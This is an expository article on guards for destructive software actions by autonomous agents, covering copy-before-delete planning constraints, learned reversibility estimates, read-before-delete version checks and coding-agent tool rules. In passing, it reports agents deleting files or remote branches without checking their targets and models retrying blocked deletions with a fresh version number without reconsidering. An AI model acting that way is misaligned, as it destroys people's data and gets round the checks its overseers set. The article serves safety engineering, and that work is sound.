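# Guards on dangerous software actions: copy-before-delete, read-before-delete and undo for autonomous agents

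## What a guard is and how it differs from removing a hazard or warning of it

A guard is a mechanism that allows a hazardous action only under stated conditions or within stated limits. In a factory, it may be a gate that cuts the power to a robot when someone opens the gate. In software, it may be a delete command that works only on files with a copy elsewhere. Software guards matter most for agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step.

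*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the standard example of what can go wrong and proposes planning rules to prevent it. An owner tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds, but it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first backing them up to tape. It has carried out the order correctly, because the order made no exception for documents with no other copy.

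An agent built on a language model (a program trained to produce text) acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or use an outside service. To free space, it might request the Unix command `rm`, which deletes files without moving them to a wastebasket. This is a destructive action, meaning one that removes or overwrites data or resources. Overwriting counts because replacing a document with an empty file loses its contents just as deleting it does. *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999), a survey of the legal risks for people who build agents, contrasts agents with ordinary software, which waits for each command from its user. An agent keeps working on a task without waiting, so there may be nobody present to take over when something goes wrong.

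Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from the harm it can cause. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as the unintended injury, loss or damage itself, including loss of property. In the disk example, the mishap is the loss of the documents, and the hazard is the agent's ability to delete the only copy of a file. The hazard exists before anything is lost, so people can address it in advance.

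### Remove, guard, warn

The standard ranks measures by effectiveness. A design that removes the hazard ranks first, followed by a design change that makes the mishap rarer or milder, an engineered device that interrupts the course of events, and a device that warns people. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone for hazards in the two gravest categories. *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Nancy Leveson (2006), gives a similar order, which is to eliminate the hazard, make it less likely, control it once it occurs and, as a useful addition, design to limit the damage.

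The military ranking is still in use, but its wording may change. In a Pentagon briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that the standard had been amended in September 2023 and that a working group had listed 62 gaps in it but had not yet decided whether to revise or replace it. A U.S. Air Force safety supplement applies the ranking from the amended edition.

For the disk-cleaning agent, removing the hazard means giving it no delete command, nor any other command that destroys data. It could still list the largest files and leave the deleting to its owner, but it could no longer clean the disk itself. A less drastic design confines the agent to a folder of temporary files that other programs can regenerate. It can then delete files without destroying anything irreplaceable, as long as nobody has saved their own work in that folder.

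One way to guard the hazard is to give the agent a delete command that first checks whether the file has a backup. The command deletes the file only if a backup exists and otherwise returns an error. The agent keeps nearly all its usefulness, but some of the hazard remains because the check may be wrong or the backup unreadable. Every guard involves this tradeoff, which is why guards are in the middle of the ranking.

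A warning adds a message but leaves the command unchanged. Weld and Etzioni cite the familiar "Do you really want to delete all your files?" as a primitive example of a program protecting people from themselves. Such a warning works if a person reads it and stops. Leveson cautions that warning signals should not be too frequent or prolonged, because people grow insensitive to constant stimuli. The problem is worse with an agent, because the agent may be the one reading the message and can answer yes.

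Some measures that look like guards rank only with signs. An instruction in an agent's prompt never to delete important files is a procedure. It may change what the agent tries, but it does nothing to the delete command. The same is true of the labels, such as "destructive", that tool makers attach to their tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that, under the protocol's specification, developers are to treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the source. The guard would be a program that reads the label and blocks the call, not the label itself. The Department of Defense states more generally that no amount of training, warning or caution can move a mishap into the category "eliminated", which it reserves for hazards that are no longer there.

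### Interlocks, and where the comparison with machines fails

The simplest machine guard is a sheet of metal or mesh between the hand and the blade. An interlock adds a condition, such as letting the machine run only while the gate is shut or stopping it when a person steps on a pressure-sensitive mat. Leveson describes an interlock as a device that enforces a sequence of events. It can ensure that event A does not happen inadvertently, that A does not happen while condition C exists, or that A happens before D. A guard on file deletion can do all three. It can require a deliberate, specific request for each deletion, block deletion while a file has no copy, and require the agent to read or copy the file first.

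Some of Leveson's design rules also apply to software guards. The hazardous function should stop if the interlock fails, so a delete command that cannot reach the backup server should delete nothing. If people can switch off an interlock for maintenance or testing, the design should keep it from staying off afterwards. Leveson also notes that when computers are introduced into machinery, designers may leave out the old physical interlocks, and the programmers may not understand the devices that their code replaces. She advises that the physical interlocks may still be necessary to protect against software errors.

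A saw guard has only one blade to cover, but many different commands can destroy a file. Heckman and Wobbrock imagine an agent that does housekeeping on a Unix computer and takes command strings from its user. An intruder intercepts a command to delete files ending in `.sav` and changes it into one that deletes everything. The agent is protected against that command and refuses it. The intruder then installs a program that does the same thing under the harmless-sounding name `save`, and the agent runs it and deletes the files.

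The case is invented and involves a villain, but an agent can find a second route to destroying a file without one. It can move another file on top of the first, write empty output into it, or run a script that no one has checked. Databases have the same problem in a less obvious form. A query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that the opening word is not enough evidence of this, because a query can call functions that do other things. A guard that only looks for forbidden names can miss these other routes. To protect the file, it has to check the effect of each action or sit at a point that every route to the file passes through.

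The other difference is speed. A light curtain in front of a robot works because the robot can stop before a person reaches it, whereas a software agent can act faster than a person can intervene. Leveson notes that a protection system which moves a process to a safe state needs enough time between detection of the hazard and the loss. A command that deletes a whole folder leaves almost no time, so an emergency stop button would be of little help to the owner of the documents. Heckman and Wobbrock concluded that designers should keep agents from deciding faster than a person can reasonably supervise, even if that means running them below full speed. Designers can also make deletions final only after some days, so that the agent can work at its own pace and the owner has until the deadline to notice.

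### Before the action and after it

That last device is a different kind of guard from the conditional delete command. Some guards act before the action, by requiring the agent to read the file, copy it, stay within a limit on the number of files, or get a person's approval. Others act afterwards, by undoing the effect or compensating for it. The military standard treats risk as a combination of the probability of a mishap and its severity. In those terms, reading, limits on what the agent may touch, and approval mostly lower the probability of losing something valuable. Undo lowers the severity, because the deletion still happens but the loss is temporary.

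In *Parallax* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents, the first defences try to stop harmful actions from running, and rollback deals with any that get through. Rollback works only if the earlier state was saved, so the system takes a snapshot, a stored copy of the affected resource, before a file deletion, an overwrite, a configuration change or a database write. Copying therefore falls somewhat between prevention and recovery, because it must happen before the action but is useful only afterwards. *Parallax* also acknowledges that a snapshot of the local machine cannot recall a sent email.

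How much an after-the-fact guard can achieve depends on whether the action is what the literature calls reversible, compensable or irreversible. An action is reversible if a known second action restores the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if nothing restores that state exactly but a later action makes up for the effect acceptably. It is irreversible if no later action can make up for the effect, or if doing so would be too burdensome. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, uses nearly the same categories and traces them to older work on long-running database transactions. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives an example of each: a box on an unsubmitted form can be unticked, a mistaken notification can be followed by a cancellation, and deleting an account's archives is irreversible.

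The word "known" matters in the first definition. According to *POLAR* (2026), classical planning counts an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. After an agent empties a folder, such a sequence helps only if the agent or its owner can find it.

Reversibility also depends on more than the command, since `rm` is reversible only if the file has a good backup. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party on whose authority the agent acts must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A backup tape in an office that only the administrator can unlock meets the first requirement but fails the second.

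### What a guard costs

A guard that keeps deleted files recoverable takes up storage, as the disk example shows. If a 1,000-gigabyte disk is 95% full, the agent has to remove a little over 50 gigabytes to get below 90%. If it must copy those files first, the copy won't fit on the same disk, and even if it did, deleting the originals would leave disk use unchanged. The copy has to go on other storage, which someone has to pay for. Delaying the deletion by a month has the same problem, because the files still take up space during that month.

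Delay is easiest to measure where the guard is a person. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent did ordinary work with no attack under way, and counted how often their guard would have stopped to request approval. The guard lets through calls that it classes as read-only or exactly restorable, subject to the client's own permissions, and requests approval for the rest. It would have done so 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have requested approval 1,895 times, so the finer classification did not reduce interruptions. These are projections from the runs of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on benchmark tasks. No person was reviewing the requests, and a real refusal would have changed what the agent did next. Still, more than one interruption per harmless task is a lot for someone who delegated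 the task to avoid doing it.

A guard can also block legitimate work. Weld and Etzioni accept this, and say the agent should refuse the order if it can reach 90% only by deleting valuable files. Refusing is right when the file is the thesis, but it irritates an owner who knows that the files are last year's duplicates, and no rule about backups would separate the two cases. Heckman and Wobbrock give a cruder example from Telescript, a 1990s system for agents that travelled between computers. Its makers limited each agent's lifespan so that a faulty one could not spread like a virus, but the limit also destroyed useful agents.

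A guard adds more software, and software has faults. Leveson warns that the more complex the design, the more likely protective equipment is to introduce errors or hazards. For instance, a copy-then-delete routine that fails to detect a full backup disk deletes the original after writing half a copy, while the owner believes the file is safe. Leveson also observes that people are less likely to bypass protection or turn it off when they can get the system running again easily and quickly after a protective stop. An owner who loses an hour to every refused deletion will eventually let the agent use plain `rm` instead.

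## Planning rules that forbid unsafe deletion

Weld and Etzioni wrote their rules for classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program, called a planner, works out a whole sequence of actions before carrying out any of them. The planner starts with a description of the world, a goal and a list of available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true when it starts, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner searches for any sequence that ends with the goal true. If the goal is to free disk space, a plan that deletes a thesis is therefore as acceptable as one that deletes a cache.

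Weld and Etzioni chose to limit damage with constraints, which a plan either meets or fails. The planner can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and meets the constraints. Weld and Etzioni also considered scoring every possible state of the world so that the planner could choose less damaging plans, but it would then have to find the best plan, and in the worst case would have to examine them all. They decided against making the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless, because this would also take too much computation.

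### The two constraints

The stronger constraint is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a logical sentence that may contain variables, such as f for any file. A substitution θ replaces the variables with particular things and so gives an instance of the sentence, Cθ. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every step j from 1 to n and every substitution θ:

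if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The constraint requires any instance of C that holds at the start to still hold after every action. This makes it an invariant, unlike a precondition, which has to hold only when its action starts.

A `dont-disturb` constraint on C does not require the agent to make C true where it was already false. If C is the condition that other people cannot read a user's files, and they can already read one when the agent starts, the agent may leave that file readable but must not make another one readable. A set of `dont-disturb` constraints never conflicts, because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. Ordinary constraints, which require certain conditions to be true, can contradict one another, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of them does.

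The weaker constraint, `restore(C)`, applies only to the final state Wₙ and gives way to the goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

In Weld and Etzioni's example, an agent uncompresses old mail files to search them. The constraint `restore(compressed(f))` allows this but requires the agent to compress the files again before it finishes, unless the owner's order requires a file to stay uncompressed. A `dont-disturb` constraint always overrides the owner's order, and the owner's order always overrides a `restore` constraint.

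The planner handles `restore` in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then adds a cleanup goal for each mess the plan makes and drops any it cannot achieve. Weld and Etzioni admit that this fails when two actions would reach the goal and the first phase picks the one whose mess cannot be cleaned up. They had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute partly to most software actions having an inverse, as `compress` has `uncompress`.

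Deleting the only copy of a file cannot be undone. If the disk's owner protects documents with `restore` instead of `dont-disturb`, the planner can delete them in its first phase, fail to find a way to recreate them in its second, and move on. A `restore` constraint therefore suits changes with a known inverse, while irreplaceable files need the stronger `dont-disturb`.

### What happens when the planner considers deleting paper.tex

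For files, Weld and Etzioni propose this constraint:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The symbol ∨ means "or", so every file must either be on tape or still exist as a file. Given the goal of reducing disk use, the planner considers adding `rm paper.tex` to its plan. Before adding any action, it uses a function named `violation` to compare each of the action's effects with each constraint. The function returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If an effect makes P false and the constraint is "P or Q", the function returns "not Q". Here the effect is that `paper.tex` is no longer a file, so the function returns "`paper.tex` is not on tape".

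If the function returns "false", no conflict is possible and the planner adds the action. Otherwise it has four possible repairs:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the planner adds the action unchanged. This doesn't apply, because `paper.tex` exists.
2. **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false when the action runs. A copy command, for instance, destroys an existing file only if the new name is already in use, so the planner could first make sure that the name is free. This doesn't apply either, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally.
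3. **Evade.** The planner can arrange for the condition that `violation` returned to be false once the action has run. It takes on a new subgoal, that `paper.tex` be on tape, and meets it by archiving the file before the deletion.
4. **Refuse.** The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to free space.

The agent can only choose evasion, which means archiving the file before deleting it, or refusal, which means leaving the file alone. The planner derives the copy-before-delete order from a statement about where files must be, so nobody had to write a separate rule for it.

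The check is fast. Its running time, O(ec), grows in proportion to the number of facts the action changes (e) times the number of elementary statements in the constraint (c). For `rm paper.tex`, e is 1 and c is 2. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusals leave fewer plans to examine, which may speed up the planner, but Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

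### Testing the rule

Weld and Etzioni do not discuss the next few cases, which are derivations from their definitions.

Suppose on Monday the agent archives `paper.tex` to tape and deletes it from the disk. On Tuesday its owner orders it to free some tape. A precondition on `rm`, such as "the file must have a backup", was satisfied on Monday and doesn't apply to Tuesday's order, so the agent may erase the last copy. The invariant prevents this. It holds for `paper.tex` when Tuesday's order arrives, because the file is on tape, and it must keep holding. The planner therefore has to copy the file back to the disk before erasing the tape, or refuse the order.

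A programmer can enforce the precondition by wrapping one command, but enforcing the invariant requires a check on every action that could remove either copy, including actions by the tape software. (A later section discusses where to put this check.) Because `dont-disturb` overrides orders, the agent will also refuse an owner's deliberate request to delete both copies until someone changes the constraint.

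The rule has other weaknesses. The condition `isa(f, file)` is true as long as a file with that name exists, whatever it contains, so an agent can erase all the text in `paper.tex` without breaking the rule. The rule also accepts an outdated backup. If the owner archived the paper in March and has worked on it until October, `written.to.tape(paper.tex)` is still true, and the rule lets the agent delete seven months of work.

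A modest repair is to list, among the effects of editing a file, that the file no longer counts as being on tape. Editing can go ahead, because the file is still on the disk, but a later deletion will require a new backup. A stricter repair names the version v in the constraint:

`dont-disturb(on.tape(f, v) ∨ on.disk(f, v))`

This covers overwriting too, but it obliges the agent to archive the old version each time it saves a new one.

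Naming the version does not protect anything created after the start, because the definition covers only instances of C that hold in W₀. A report that the agent writes halfway through its task was on neither tape nor disk at the start, so C does not hold for it in W₀ and the agent may delete it freely. This is convenient for scratch files, but in a week-long task the agent could also delete the report the owner was waiting for. Comparing each state with the one just before it, instead of with W₀, would close this gap, but the agent would then have to archive every scratch file before deleting it.

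The first repair, disavowal, can let the agent delete every copy of a file. Suppose a file is on tape but not on the disk when the agent starts. The agent copies it to the disk and then erases the tape, which is legal because the file is now on the disk. Next it considers deleting the disk copy. The effect of that deletion, "this is not a file", was true at the start, so the repair as worded permits the deletion and the planner adds it. Both copies are now gone, although the constraint held at the start and the definition forbids this result. To be safe, the planner should check whether the whole constraint was false for that file at the start, not whether the single effect was true. The two checks give the same answer when a constraint is one elementary statement, but not when it contains an "or".

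These rules assume, as classical planning does, that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nobody else changes anything, that each action is indivisible and has fully predictable effects, and that someone has listed every fact each action changes. In practice, a disk-cleaning agent may not know whether a file is on tape, the file's owner may be saving files while the agent works, a copy can stop halfway, and no one can list the effects of a script that nobody has read. Weld and Etzioni recognized these limits and named relaxing the first two assumptions as the most important open question.

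### Learning which actions can be undone

Later researchers tried to replace the handwritten list of effects with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, or rule for choosing actions. They wanted the agent to learn from experience which actions it can undo.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that brings everything back to the starting state. Training the reset policy also produces an estimate of how well it would do after any given action. If the reward for resetting is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. The agent checks the estimate before taking any action the forward policy proposes. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent does not take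 the action and the reset policy takes over.

This method is a guard with a learned precondition. It was tested by counting hard resets, in which a person has to put things back. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% with little or no increase in the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation of an arm pushing a puck that could slide out of reach, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than one trained the usual way, but eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. On a simulated running robot that could jump off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more reward, because the robot spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

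The estimates come from neural networks, which can be badly wrong about situations not covered in their training. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several networks and compared their estimates. With only one network, the agent in the puck task failed to learn and still needed many hard resets.

The paper reports a more basic limit: the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. For a robot, this means a person has to retrieve the puck. An agent that must delete valuable files to learn that deletion is permanent offers little protection, unless it can practise on worthless files and apply what it learns to valuable ones. The method also counted all hard resets as equally bad, so it treated breaking a wine glass as no worse than pushing a block out of reach.

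*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates whether an action can be undone without using a reset policy. It defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all possible policies, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. That is hard to compute, so the paper uses a simpler estimate based on the order in which states occur. If an agent moves freely between two rooms, a record of its movements will show each room before the other about equally often. If a vase is always whole first and broken afterwards, the change probably can't be undone.

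One way to estimate whether an action can be undone is to train a network on shuffled pairs of observations from the agent's own history to predict which came first. An action's score is the estimated probability that the state before it will turn up later than the state after it. This score is provably at least half the true probability that the agent will return to the earlier state under its current policy, so a score of 0.01 means the agent has at most a 2% chance of getting back. A high score doesn't show that the agent is likely to get back, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the probability of return.

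Because the score is measured under the agent's current policy, it can be low even for a file deletion that is easy to undo. Suppose deleted files go to a wastebasket that the agent never opens. In the agent's history, every file exists first and is gone later, so the score is low, even though two clicks would restore the file. Grinsztajn and colleagues have a result that covers all policies, but it is weak. If the agent takes every available action with a probability of at least ρ, an action that can be undone with certainty in K steps has a score of at least ρᴷ/2. With ρ at 0.1 and K at 5, only a score below five in a million would rule out such an undo.

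They used the score in two ways. One agent received a penalty for actions that seemed hard to reverse, but could still take them if the reward was large enough. The other rejected any action that scored below a threshold and sampled again until one passed, which is more similar to `dont-disturb`. They tested this second agent in a small world where grass turns brown permanently when the agent steps on it. After learning the scores from random movements, the agent learned to reach its goal along a stone path without spoiling any grass during training. The penalised agent consistently solved all 1,000 test levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes and can easily get one stuck against a wall. The scores were also accurate in hard cases, including a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo.

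Neither method measures harm. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an irreversible action can be good, for example when it permanently removes a risk. Deleting a cache may be as irreversible as deleting a thesis, and an agent that refuses to do either will free little disk space.

### What became of the learned guards

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) argue that the 2021 method depends too heavily on the agent's habits, looks only at a fixed stretch of time, applies one threshold to every situation and cannot undo mistakes. They replaced its network with a count of how often the agent returned to a state within a set number of steps, and added a rollback that puts the agent back one step when an action turns out much worse than expected.

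They then tested the parts separately on two toy problems and found that the learned reversibility estimate didn't help. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, an ordinary agent fell 2.2 times per episode, compared with 2.4 times with the reversibility penalty alone and 0.004 times with rollback alone. In a taxi simulation, the ordinary agent made about 110 illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode, and rollback alone reduced this to nearly zero.

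This is weaker evidence for undo over prediction than it looks, because the test favours undo. Rollback assumes that the earlier state can be restored, which is in doubt when an agent deletes a file. A fall in the cliff problem only loses the agent points and returns it to the start, so nothing irreversible happens. In the taxi simulation, the agent with rollback alone needed it about 110 times per episode, almost exactly as often as the ordinary agent made illegal moves. It seems to have kept making the same mistakes while rollback reversed them.

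Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested the learned methods in simulated worlds where some mistakes are permanent. They varied the danger from 0 to 1, for example by moving a robot's target closer to the edge of a table. To check whether a state was recoverable, they saved the simulation, searched for a way back and restored the saved state. As the danger grew, agents that trained without resets became trapped more often, including those using the methods of Eysenbach and colleagues and of Sorstkins and colleagues. In one robot task, the share of runs that ended in a trap rose from 10% to 95%. When Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf within reach just below the edge, objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in a trap because the robot could retrieve them, much as a user can retrieve a file from a wastebasket.

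A learned guard that is nearly always right may not be good enough for an agent that runs all year, because the risk of permanent loss accumulates with each action. If every action has a probability ε of causing permanent loss, the chance of getting through t actions without one is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε at one in a thousand, that chance is about 37% for a thousand actions and less than 1% for five thousand.

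They also criticise estimates based on the order of events. An object lying out of reach on the floor does not visibly change from one moment to the next, and neither does one resting safely on a table, so the order of observations cannot distinguish them. This is a serious objection to using such an estimate to detect that an agent is already stuck. It matters less for a guard on deletion, which has to judge the step from "file exists" to "file is gone", because that step has a direction.

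Shaik and Venkataraman built a guard that estimates the chance of recovery and takes over when that chance is too low. In a navigation task with a trap on the route, the guard cut the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero at a danger setting of 0.25 and from 85% to 21% at 0.5, but made almost no difference at 0.75. A version given perfect information about what was recoverable never fell into the trap, but at the two highest danger settings it also never reached the goal.

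In the table task, the guard predicted falls very accurately but prevented hardly any, because the object was already sliding and the arm could not get in front of it. Preventing a file deletion is easy once the program has established that the file is the only copy, because it can always skip `rm`. The hard part is establishing this, since a disk has no simulator in which to search for other copies.

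Some of the 2026 work on language-model agents again relies on descriptions written in advance. Waghmare and Sufi cite *Leave no Trace* but use a registry of reversibility classes, and *Revisable by Design* also assigns each action a class. *POLAR* searches annotated relations between tool calls for a way to return to an earlier state. If one call is the inverse of another, the relation keeps its full annotated weight. If the second call only compensates for the first, *POLAR* multiplies the weight by one minus the loss. A relation that is valid only within some bound, which might be a recovery period, scores zero once the bound no longer holds. Calls that use something up or have effects outside the system also score zero.

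Like the 1994 lists of effects, these annotations are reliable only if someone writes them correctly and keeps them up to date. If a developer records "restore" as the plain inverse of "delete" and an administrator later switches off the wastebasket, the formula still gives that relation the same score.

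## Reading before deleting

A list of what each command does can record that `rm` is irreversible, but the agent has to look in `/data/old` to learn that it holds a colleague's measurements. Under a read requirement, the agent may delete or overwrite a file only after reading it. An agent that looks first can notice that it is in the wrong folder, that it has logged in to the live server instead of the test server, or that a supposed cache contains a thesis. In the PocketOS incident, which the next section describes, the agent did not check its target.

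A complete read requirement has five steps:

1. Work out exactly which files the command will affect.
2. Read their contents, or at least their metadata, such as size, owner and date of last change.
3. Record a version for each file. This can be a number that goes up with every change, or a hash, a short string computed from the contents that in practice differs whenever they differ.
4. At the moment of deletion, compare the recorded version with the current one.
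5. If they differ, delete nothing and make the agent read the file again.

The name in a delete command may not be the name of what it deletes. If `cache` is a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location, and it leads to a folder of family photographs, then `rm cache/*` deletes the photographs. If a script runs `rm -r "$OLD"/*` and the variable `OLD` has no value, the command becomes `rm -r /*`, which targets the whole disk. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, the software that surrounds a language model and runs its tool calls, that follows the links in every path and rejects any path that leads outside the project folder. The agent should also expand a wildcard such as `*.log` into a list of names only once, read those files and delete from that list, because a second expansion may match new files.

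### The gap between checking and deleting

Suppose an agent finds a file that looks empty while its owner is working on it.

| Time | Agent | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads `draft.tex`, version 17, which contains only a title | |
| 10:00:01 | | Saves three new pages as version 18 |
| 10:00:02 | Deletes `draft.tex` | |

A file can change after an agent reads it but before the agent deletes it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 simulated office tasks for language-model agents. They found 56 in which it could occur, because a tool call relied on something read by an earlier call not having changed. That count doesn't measure how often the problem caused damage. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one other paper on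 the problem in agents, a study of ten web-browsing agents.

In one group of tasks, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.70 seconds, mostly because the model had to interpret the first result before making the second call. Lilienthal and Hong combined each pair into a single tool, which cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. This is a poor remedy for deletion because a tool that reads and deletes in one call doesn't let the model see the contents first, and 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another program to save a file.

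A better design keeps the reading separate and combines only the version check with the deletion. The agent asks the storage system to delete `draft.tex` only if its version is still 17. The system does this atomically, so no other process can act partway through. If the owner saves first, the version becomes 18 and the deletion fails. If the deletion happens first, the owner's editor still has the new pages in memory and can save them as a new file.

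AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, announced conditional deletes for its S3 storage service in *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025). S3 gives each stored object a tag that changes when the object does. As AWS explains in *How to perform conditional deletes*, a program sends the tag with its delete request, and S3 returns an error and deletes nothing if the tag no longer matches. A program can send an asterisk instead, but S3 then checks only that the object exists. *Enforce conditional deletes on Amazon S3 buckets* describes a policy that the storage owner can use to reject any delete request without a tag or an asterisk.

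The ordinary `rm` command has no such option. FreeBSD, a Unix operating system, added a partial equivalent in 2019, a function named `funlinkat`. It deletes a file the program already has open, unless another file has since replaced it. It doesn't check whether the file's contents have changed, so it would detect a save by an editor that swaps in a new file, but not by one that writes the three pages into the old file.

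In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested the atomic check on sixteen kinds of database operation, including the deletion of unused files. They had a second program change the data between the check and the write. A separate check followed by a write caused harm in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. When the version comparison was part of the write, none of the 3,520 trials caused harm.

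In the experiment, the change always happens between the check and the action, which is the worst case. When up to sixteen programs made changes at random times instead, writing after a separate check caused harm in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66% for writing without a check. Checking again just before deletion therefore removes most of the risk of accidental harm. Making the check and deletion a single atomic step is still worthwhile for an agent that deletes thousands of files, or where an attacker can choose when to make the change.

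The harness should also keep the version number instead of relying on the model to supply it. When Zheng and colleagues let the model supply the number, 4.9% of decisions led to harmful writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If it saw 17 but wrote 18, and somebody had meanwhile saved version 18, the check passed even though the model had read only version 17. When the harness kept the number, there were no harmful writes in the same tests.

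### Which changes should stop a deletion

A version check blocks a deletion if the record has changed at all, even in a way that doesn't matter. In the forced tests, it blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe, for instance after a program had updated an audit field. Zheng and colleagues compared the version check with a check on stated conditions, such as "nothing refers to this file, and nobody has already deleted it". The condition check blocked none of the safe actions and stopped every harmful one that its conditions covered.

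Checking a file before deleting it failed to catch dangers that the conditions did not cover. In one test, a job started to use a file after the agent had found it unused. The reference to the file was in another table, so the file's own record and version had not changed, and both kinds of check allowed the deletion every time. Making the delete command also search for references helped if the reference was already there, but failed in all 100 trials in which the other program was still adding it. The deletions became safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything, which raised the typical time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

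Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, use a broader version check for multiple agents working on the same code. Their system rejects an agent's write if any file the agent has read has since changed, even if the file being written has not. This would catch a new reference if the agent had read the file containing it. The drawback is that the system rejects more writes as the agent reads more files.

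The crude version check seems better for an irreplaceable document, because a forgotten condition can lead to its loss, while an unnecessary refusal only requires the agent to read it again. A guard can also apply both checks.

How well a guard works depends heavily on what the agent does after a refusal. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models a series of blocked actions, none of which was safe to retry. When the error message reported only that the version had changed, and the model saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried in 48.2% of cases. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, they retried in 1.6%. A version check can force an agent to read the data again, but a retry with the new version number will pass even if the agent hasn't reconsidered the action.

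### What coding agents enforce

Several coding agents have a read requirement, but mainly for their editing tools. Anthropic's reference for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two of these tools. Edit replaces a passage in a file, and Write creates a file or replaces an existing one entirely. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must read an existing file before using either tool on it. Newer models can edit or overwrite most files without reading them first, as long as the Read tool is available and reading the file would not require the user's permission.

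The exemption is easier to defend for Edit than for Write. Edit works only if the model quotes exactly the passage it wants to replace, which is hard to do for a file it has never seen. Write doesn't require this, so a newer model can overwrite a file it has never opened. Oddly, if Read returns only the first part of a file because the file is too long, the model must read the rest before it can overwrite the file.

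*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes stricter rules in OpenDev, an open-source agent. Its tool for writing files cannot overwrite an existing one, and its editing tool returns an error if the file has changed since the agent last read it. *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, and dcode's *tools* (2026), part of a small coding agent, both require the agent to read a file before editing it and reread it if it has changed. Feldman's *Fix stale edits* added a check for changed files to the agent in Zed, a code editor.

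None of this necessarily applies to `rm`, which the agent runs through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Anthropic's reference gives no read requirement for shell commands. In manual mode, Claude Code instead asks the user's permission for all but a set of read-only commands. OpenDev compares shell commands with a list of dangerous patterns such as `rm -rf /`, but the patterns Bui gives would not match `rm paper.tex`. A rule about editing local files would also not prevent the deletion of remote git branches (lines of work stored on a server), which appears in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour.

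Developers also have a financial reason to do without the editing tools. When Fan and colleagues gave their agents only a shell, removing the file tools also removed the read-before-write check. Models that were good at using the shell still worked effectively, at substantially lower cost.

### Reading the consequences in advance

Reading a file shows what it contains, but not what a complicated command will do to it. A dry run reports the effects of a command without carrying it out. `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. In dcode, a function named `Declare` reports what any tool call would touch, so the program can apply its rules before the call runs. OpenDev lets users install scripts that add `--dry-run` to an agent's commands. This works for programs that support the option. The standard Linux `rm` doesn't recognise it and deletes nothing, but a home-made script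 might ignore it and delete the files.

Plan-then-apply tools make the dry run a regular stage of the work. Terraform, which sets up and removes cloud servers, can list everything it intends to create, change or destroy before it starts. (A later section discusses approval of such plans by a person.)

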